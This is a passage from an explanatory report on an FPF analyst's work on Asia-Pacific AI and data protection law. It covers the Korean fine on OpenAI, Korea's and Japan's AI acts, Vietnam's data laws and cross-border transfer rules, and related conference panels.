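The commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than US$3,000, for failing to report the leak within 24 hours. The leak affected 687 users in South Korea. The commission imposed no penalty for poor security because it decided that OpenAI had not neglected the protective measures normally expected of it. It also recommended changes after finding, among other things, that OpenAI's privacy policy was available only in English and that it had no separate procedure for consent.

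Paulger groups the South Korean decision with those in Italy and Japan, and lists the lack of a legal basis for training among their common issues. That makes the case sound broader than it was. The penalty was for late reporting, and The Asia Business Daily mentions no ruling on whether OpenAI could lawfully train on scraped data.

In March 2024, after a wider review of the industry, the PIPC recommended privacy improvements to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Naver and the Korean company Wrtn, as MLex reported in *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft among AI firms asked to improve privacy measures* (2024). Paulger's report came out two months later, but its list of South Korean measures ends in August 2023 and doesn't include this review.

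### Recommendations

Paulger has two recommendations for policymakers. The first is to align new frameworks with each other and with international ones, such as the G7's. Roundtable participants wanted common definitions of terms like "foundation model", and he suggests taking these from international standards bodies.

Second, he recommends that regulators explain how existing laws apply to generative AI. Only the Japanese and South Korean data protection authorities had done so by May 2024, and their guidance was preliminary. Regulators within each jurisdiction should also work together to find gaps and contradictions between their rules.

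The six takeaways for industry are good practices drawn from the voluntary frameworks. Companies should set up internal governance, check training data and output for bias, and build in privacy protection from the start. They should also test systems for safety and security, explain how they work and what their limits are, and make AI-generated content identifiable. Paulger acknowledges that some of the tools are immature. Watermarks for text were still at an early stage, and synthetic data, which imitates the patterns of real records, can sometimes reveal the identities of people in those records.

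This part is a useful checklist, but it doesn't rank the measures by cost or effectiveness. The measures also can't solve the problem of scraped sensitive data, since a company with excellent internal policies may still lack a legal basis for processing it.

### The case for and against common rules

Paulger argues that jurisdictions should align their rules because rules that differ, overlap or conflict may make compliance more expensive, which could discourage investment and delay useful technology. He says such rules could also leave people with uneven protection. He doesn't estimate the costs or give an example of a company withholding a product because of conflicting rules.

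Amazon Web Services made the same complaint in October 2026, arguing that differing national rules discourage investment in AI, according to a report by the Korean news agency Newspim on the company's view of South Korea's AI law (Shim, 2026). The company has a commercial interest in uniform rules, so its argument is evidence of what cloud companies want rather than of how much fragmentation costs.

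Some differences between the rules are justified. China's regulations serve political aims that its neighbours may not share. Governments can also learn from each other's experiments, whereas any mistake in a common rule adopted too early would apply everywhere. Alignment would require choosing which approach becomes the common standard, and Paulger does not make that choice. Singapore's approach to public data would allow developers to train on the woman's blog post, while Australia's would require her consent for the part about her illness.

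His case is strongest where two rules in one jurisdiction contradict each other, because a company can't obey both. Across borders, his case supports making laws interoperable more than it supports making them identical. Shared definitions, test methods and documents would reduce duplicate work and still let each country decide which uses of data to allow.

Lee and Nam (2026) reported in ZDNet Korea that when enforcement of the European Union's AI Act expanded in August 2026, people in the South Korean industry expected little additional effect at home because the country already had its own AI law. Companies expanding abroad still had to prepare. This is only an expectation, but it suggests that separate laws are less of a burden when their requirements overlap.

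### Later laws and guidance

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is the largest change since Paulger's comparison. China is no longer the only one of the five jurisdictions with binding rules made for AI. Paulger had correctly reported that South Korea planned a comprehensive law, though the bill he examined did not specifically address generative AI. Japan has also passed its AI Promotion Act since the comparison.

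An amendment to the Korean act followed on 21 July 2026. It requires public institutions to consider AI products and services first and supports people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *Half a Year of the AI Basic Act* (2026). Businesses were still raising concerns about how to determine which systems count as "high-impact". The government has concentrated on guidance rather than punishment in the act's first year, Shim reports, so the law is less strict in practice than the word "binding" might imply.

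The South Korean government has also continued to issue voluntary rules, announcing national AI ethics principles with three core values and seven guidelines in August 2026. Experts cited in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) said the principles were closer to a declaration of values than to enforceable rules. The government plans to add practical examples and checklists for particular sectors.

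South Korea's data protection authority has moved in the direction Paulger recommended. In August 2023, it had set out principles for handling personal data at each stage of AI development and promised companies quick legal interpretations (press release, *Trust-Based AI Data Rules Take Their First Step*, 2023). It has since published privacy guidelines for users of generative AI services. In July 2026, it added guidelines on privacy in public-sector AI, an area Paulger's study had excluded.

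Singapore published the final version of its generative AI framework on 30 May 2024, a week after the Seoul launch, according to Clyde & Co's *Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024). Paulger could analyse only the January draft. Singapore's data protection authority also issued guidelines in 2024 on personal data in AI systems that make recommendations and decisions. They cover the use of personal data to develop and train these systems, according to the law firm Ashurst. Paulger did not count such guidance as guidance on generative AI. According to the OECD, Singapore opened a testing programme in July 2025 that connects companies building or using generative AI applications with specialist testers.

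The Future of Privacy Forum's website also has a print file of Paulger's report labelled "2025 update", but its account of the law dates from 2024. The file is dated May 2024, and its executive summary has the same wording as the 2024 version. Paulger's introduction still describes the Korean law as a bill.

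## Analysing new laws in Japan and Vietnam, 2025 to 2026

In his 2024 report, Paulger listed Japan among the countries relying on voluntary guidelines for AI. Japan's parliament passed an AI law a year later, and Vietnam enacted two data laws within seven months of each other. The Future of Privacy Forum's staff page lists an analysis of the Japanese act and two versions of a brief on the Vietnamese laws under his name. He published a study of cross-border data transfers in July 2026.

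### Japan's AI Promotion Act

The Japanese parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, a Future of Privacy Forum blog post from the same year, relies on a machine translation of the act. Two interns, Darren Ang and James Jerin Akash, helped with the first draft of the post.

The act is a "fundamental law", a type of Japanese statute that sets out principles and national policy instead of detailed rules. It creates an AI Strategy Headquarters in the cabinet to draw up a national Basic AI Plan. The prime minister chairs the headquarters, and all other ministers are members. The government must also promote research, widen access to computing power and datasets, issue guidelines in line with international standards, and analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights. The Cabinet Office has since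 approved the plan, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*.

Companies that develop, sell or use AI have one duty, to "endeavor to cooperate" with the government's measures. Such duties are common in Japanese legislation and are not binding. If an employer's recruitment software rejected women more often than equally qualified men, the government could collect information and advise the employer, but it could not fine the employer under this act. According to the post, which cites Japanese news reports, the government could probably publish the names of companies in serious cases.

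The post calls the act "innovation-first" because its main purpose is economic growth. Japan ranked only 12th in the world for private AI investment in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, and the government wanted to make it the world's "most AI-friendly country". The government left out penalties to avoid discouraging investment and experiments. The post presents this as a continuation of Japan's long preference for guidelines. However, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the government favoured strong regulation in early 2024 and changed its view as other major countries came to see strict rules as a barrier to innovation.

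The post compares the act with the AI laws of South Korea and the European Union:

| | Japan | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses of AI | None | None | Some |
| Extra duties for risky systems | None | "High-impact" systems, such as those in health care and energy | "High-risk" systems |
| Maximum fine | None | 30 million won (about US$21,000) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

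Other summaries support this description. The entry in the OECD's policy database (2026), supplied by Japan's contact point, says that the act promotes AI and encourages voluntary action rather than imposing strict regulation. Bird & Bird's *Japan's New AI Act* also uses the term "innovation-first". Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan* adds that parliamentary discussions indicated that the act should apply to foreign companies too, which the post does not cover.

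The post concedes that the act "may appear toothless" compared with the European fines, but argues that public naming could seriously damage a brand in Japan, where companies highly value their reputation. That is plausible for a well-known consumer business, but less so for a small developer or a foreign company with few Japanese customers. The post gives no example of a company that changed its conduct after being named.

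Its better answer is that Japan already has a comprehensive data protection law that also applies to AI. The International Bar Association's *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI* also describes the new act as one part of a framework that includes the 2024 business guidelines and official guidance on privacy and copyright law. A company's enforceable duties therefore still come mainly from older laws, as they did when Paulger compared the five jurisdictions in 2024.

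The post does not predict whether light rules will attract developers. Companies may move to places with fewer obligations, or customers may prefer AI that meets European standards. The supply of data, computing power and skilled staff also affects where companies invest.

### Vietnam's two data laws

*Making Sense of Vietnam's Latest Data Protection and Governance Regime* (Shivhare, Lee and Paulger, 2025) examines Vietnam's Law on Personal Data Protection and Law on Data. Sakshi Shivhare, the first author, is an India-qualified lawyer and a policy associate in FPF's Asia-Pacific office. The brief does not identify who wrote which part, so its opinions belong to all three authors.

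Vietnam enacted the personal data law on 26 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It replaced the 2023 decree, which had less legal force because any conflicting statute overrode it. The Data Law dates from 30 November 2024 (the brief's introduction places it in 2025) and took effect on 1 July 2025. It covers all digital data, including non-personal data. It also establishes a national data centre and sets special conditions for "core" and "important" data, whose transfer must not endanger national defence or security.

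Consent remains the default legal basis for processing personal data. People must give it freely, knowing what data an organisation wants to process, who will use it and why, and what rights they have. Each purpose needs separate consent, so a fitness app could not use a single tick box for both workout tracking and advertising. Organisations can process data without consent in emergencies, for the work of state agencies, to perform a contract, or in other cases the law specifies.

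The law still does not include a legitimate interests basis, which Paulger suggested in 2022 for jurisdictions that lacked one. Shivhare and colleagues consider the law restrictive and warn that this could cause difficulties for businesses that want to expand internationally. They do not examine whether the stricter rule protects people better.

Vietnam offers only one mechanism for transferring personal data abroad. The exporter must file a transfer impact assessment, which documents the risks of the transfer, with the Ministry of Public Security. European law offers several other routes, including standard contracts, and is enforced by independent authorities, whereas the Vietnamese ministry handles data protection alongside national security and public order.

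For example, a travel agency in Hanoi that keeps its customer database on servers in Singapore has to file the assessment within 60 days of starting the transfer. The ministry then has 15 days to decide whether it is satisfactory. The agency files only once, but has to update the assessment every six months if anything has changed, and immediately if it adds a new line of business. It does not need an assessment to book a customer's hotel abroad, help with a visa application or store staff records in the cloud.

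If the agency were a small enterprise, it would be exempt for five years unless it handled sensitive data or the data of 100,000 people. The authors point out that 100,000 is not many in a country of 101 million. The rule on sensitive data may matter more. Vietnam's list includes bank details, transaction history, location data and log-in details for online accounts, so few small businesses that sell online are likely to qualify for the exemption.

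The personal data law also introduced specific fines for the first time, as PwC Vietnam's *New Personal Data Protection Law* (2025) notes:

- Most violations carry a fine of up to 3 billion dong, about US$115,000.
- Breaking the transfer rules can cost an organisation up to 5% of its turnover in the previous year.
- Buying or selling personal data can cost up to ten times the revenue from the violation.

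In the last two cases, the maximum is 3 billion dong if the calculation gives a lower figure or there is no turnover or revenue. Individuals face half the fines for organisations. The brief says Vietnam's fines are lower than the European Union's, which it puts at up to €20 million. But the European limit for large companies is 4% of worldwide turnover, so Vietnam's percentage for illegal transfers is higher.

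The two laws overlap when personal data is also "core" or "important". Under the personal data law, a company that has completed its transfer assessment does not need another under other data laws. However, draft decrees under the Data Law would still apply their own requirements to core and important personal data. The Data Law also calls for regular assessments, whereas the personal data law requires a single assessment, which the company updates when circumstances change. In the January 2026 analysis, it was unclear how the government would resolve these differences. The analysis still referred to draft decrees, although CMS's *Demystifying Vietnam's New Laws Regulating Data and Navigating Key Compliance for Businesses* reports that the government has released a decree with measures to implement the Data Law.

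Another decree, issued under the cybersecurity law, requires companies to store certain data about Vietnamese users in Vietnam, including account names and lists of friends. In January 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) listed five Vietnamese laws and decrees that restrict data transfers. Shivhare and her co-authors advise organisations to classify their data first to determine which of these rules apply.

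### The January 2026 update

When the brief first appeared in December 2025, the government had published only a draft of the decree implementing the personal data law. Shivhare and colleagues warned that companies might have little time to prepare. The government enacted the final decree on 31 December, and both the decree and the law took effect the next day, a date the law firm DFDL confirms. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) then revised the brief to include the decree, as it explained in *FPF Releases an Updated Issue Brief on Vietnam's Law*.

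| Subject | December 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Filing a transfer assessment | Procedure not final | Within 60 days, with a decision 15 days later |
| Number of people at which small businesses lose their exemption | 100,000 or 500,000, depending on the type of business | 100,000 |
| Personal data in AI systems | Detailed rules still to come | Organisations must tell people about automated processing and explain how the algorithm works |
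| Licences for data processing services | Not covered | Required |

The most important addition is the licence for organisations that provide services such as data analysis, credit scoring or the use of personal data in AI and cloud computing. The person in charge of data processing must be a Vietnamese citizen living permanently in Vietnam, which could be a serious obstacle for foreign providers.

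The update also removed a warning that the law left too many details to later regulations. It kept the broader view that impact assessments are central to the system, but that companies cannot be sure how the ministry will judge them.

Both versions mention Vietnam's AI law, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025, effective March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into three risk levels, prohibits some uses and creates a fund for AI development. The paper describes the same combination of promotion and regulation in the Japanese and South Korean acts. The comparison fits South Korea better, since Japan's act has no risk levels or prohibitions.

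### The 2026 study of cross-border transfers

*Navigating Cross-Border Data Transfers in the APAC Region* (Paulger, 2026), which updates an FPF brief from September 2023, also uses Vietnam as one of its main examples. Paulger is the only named author, and Josh Lee edited the text. The main table compares nine jurisdictions: Australia, Bangladesh, China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Sri Lanka, Thailand and Vietnam.

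Paulger finds that the laws are becoming more alike in some respects and less alike in others. More jurisdictions accept safeguards that exporters can put in place themselves, such as standard contracts and binding corporate rules. Thailand, for example, has recognised the model contracts of the European Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) since March 2024. That month, China exempted many routine transfers from its formal procedures, including those necessary for contracts and staff management. But governments are keeping tighter control over data they consider important for security, as Vietnam does under its Data Law.

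He also reports that more jurisdictions are adopting "whitelists" of countries to which organisations may freely send data. So far, this has mostly changed laws rather than practice. Australia and Thailand can approve countries but had not approved any by July 2026. Malaysia abolished its official list, which it had never used, and now lets companies decide whether another country's law is "substantially similar". ABLI's 2020 paper had called this kind of self-assessment unrealistic, but Malaysia's regulator issued guidelines in April 2025 to help companies comply.

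India has the opposite system, a "blacklist", under which data can go anywhere unless the government restricts the transfer. Paulger's account of it is inconsistent. In his overview, he writes that the final rules of November 2025 repeated this liberal approach after an earlier draft had appeared to add restrictions, but in his analysis of trends, he cites the implementing rules as an example of new restrictions and requirements to store data locally. Both can be partly true, because the government can restrict transfers by order, which makes the system less predictable than its default rule suggests.

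The OECD's *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation* independently supports his finding that restrictions are returning. It found that data localisation measures in Southeast Asia were growing in number and strictness.

### Workshops and conference panels

On 8 July 2025, Paulger, Shivhare and Bilal Mohamed, then an FPF policy analyst based in India, led a workshop in Singapore on privacy-enhancing technologies. According to Ang and Akash's *FPF at PDP Week 2025*, the workshop used a draft guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator to help companies choose suitable technologies. The programme in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Personal Data Protection Week 2025* (2025) also listed exercises on planning, introducing and monitoring these technologies.

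Two examples came up in another session that day. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a customer could show that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A hospital could use it to have an outside company calculate average treatment times without showing the company any patient's record.

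Two days later, Paulger moderated a panel on Australia's 2024 privacy amendments. Ang and Akash record the panellists' views but not his. The privacy consultant Annelies Moens described new rules on automated decisions and data transfers, and a new right to sue over serious invasions of privacy. Dora Amoah of Boeing thought the threshold for such lawsuits was high because they required intent, and that companies could avoid liability with procedures to prevent deliberate or reckless misconduct. Rachel Baker of Salesforce advised businesses to do more than the law required, since Australians increasingly expected further rights, such as the right to have their data deleted.

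Paulger spoke on a panel at a conference in Sydney on 3 December 2025 about the problems that Australian and New Zealand businesses face elsewhere in the region. The IAPP slides, which contain the only panel contribution on record under his name, list his three main points: "APAC is a patchwork", engage with local ecosystems, and pay attention to data flows.

On 21 July 2026, he moderated a panel on biometric data, wearable devices and "physical AI", meaning AI that acts in the physical world, such as a robot. Koek and Curatella report in *FPF at the Singapore Data Festival 2026* that the panellists considered existing data protection principles broad enough for these technologies but wanted them clarified. For instance, if someone's smart glasses record passers-by, it is unclear whether the manufacturer or the wearer should be responsible under data protection law. A recording light helps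 only if passers-by notice it and understand what the device is doing.

The day before the panel, Singapore's data protection authority published its final guidelines on personal data in generative AI. They confirm that the exception for publicly available data covers web scraping, which supports the reading of Singapore's law in Paulger's 2024 report. Developers who instead rely on consent must tell people specifically about AI training, and a general reference to "new product development" is not enough.
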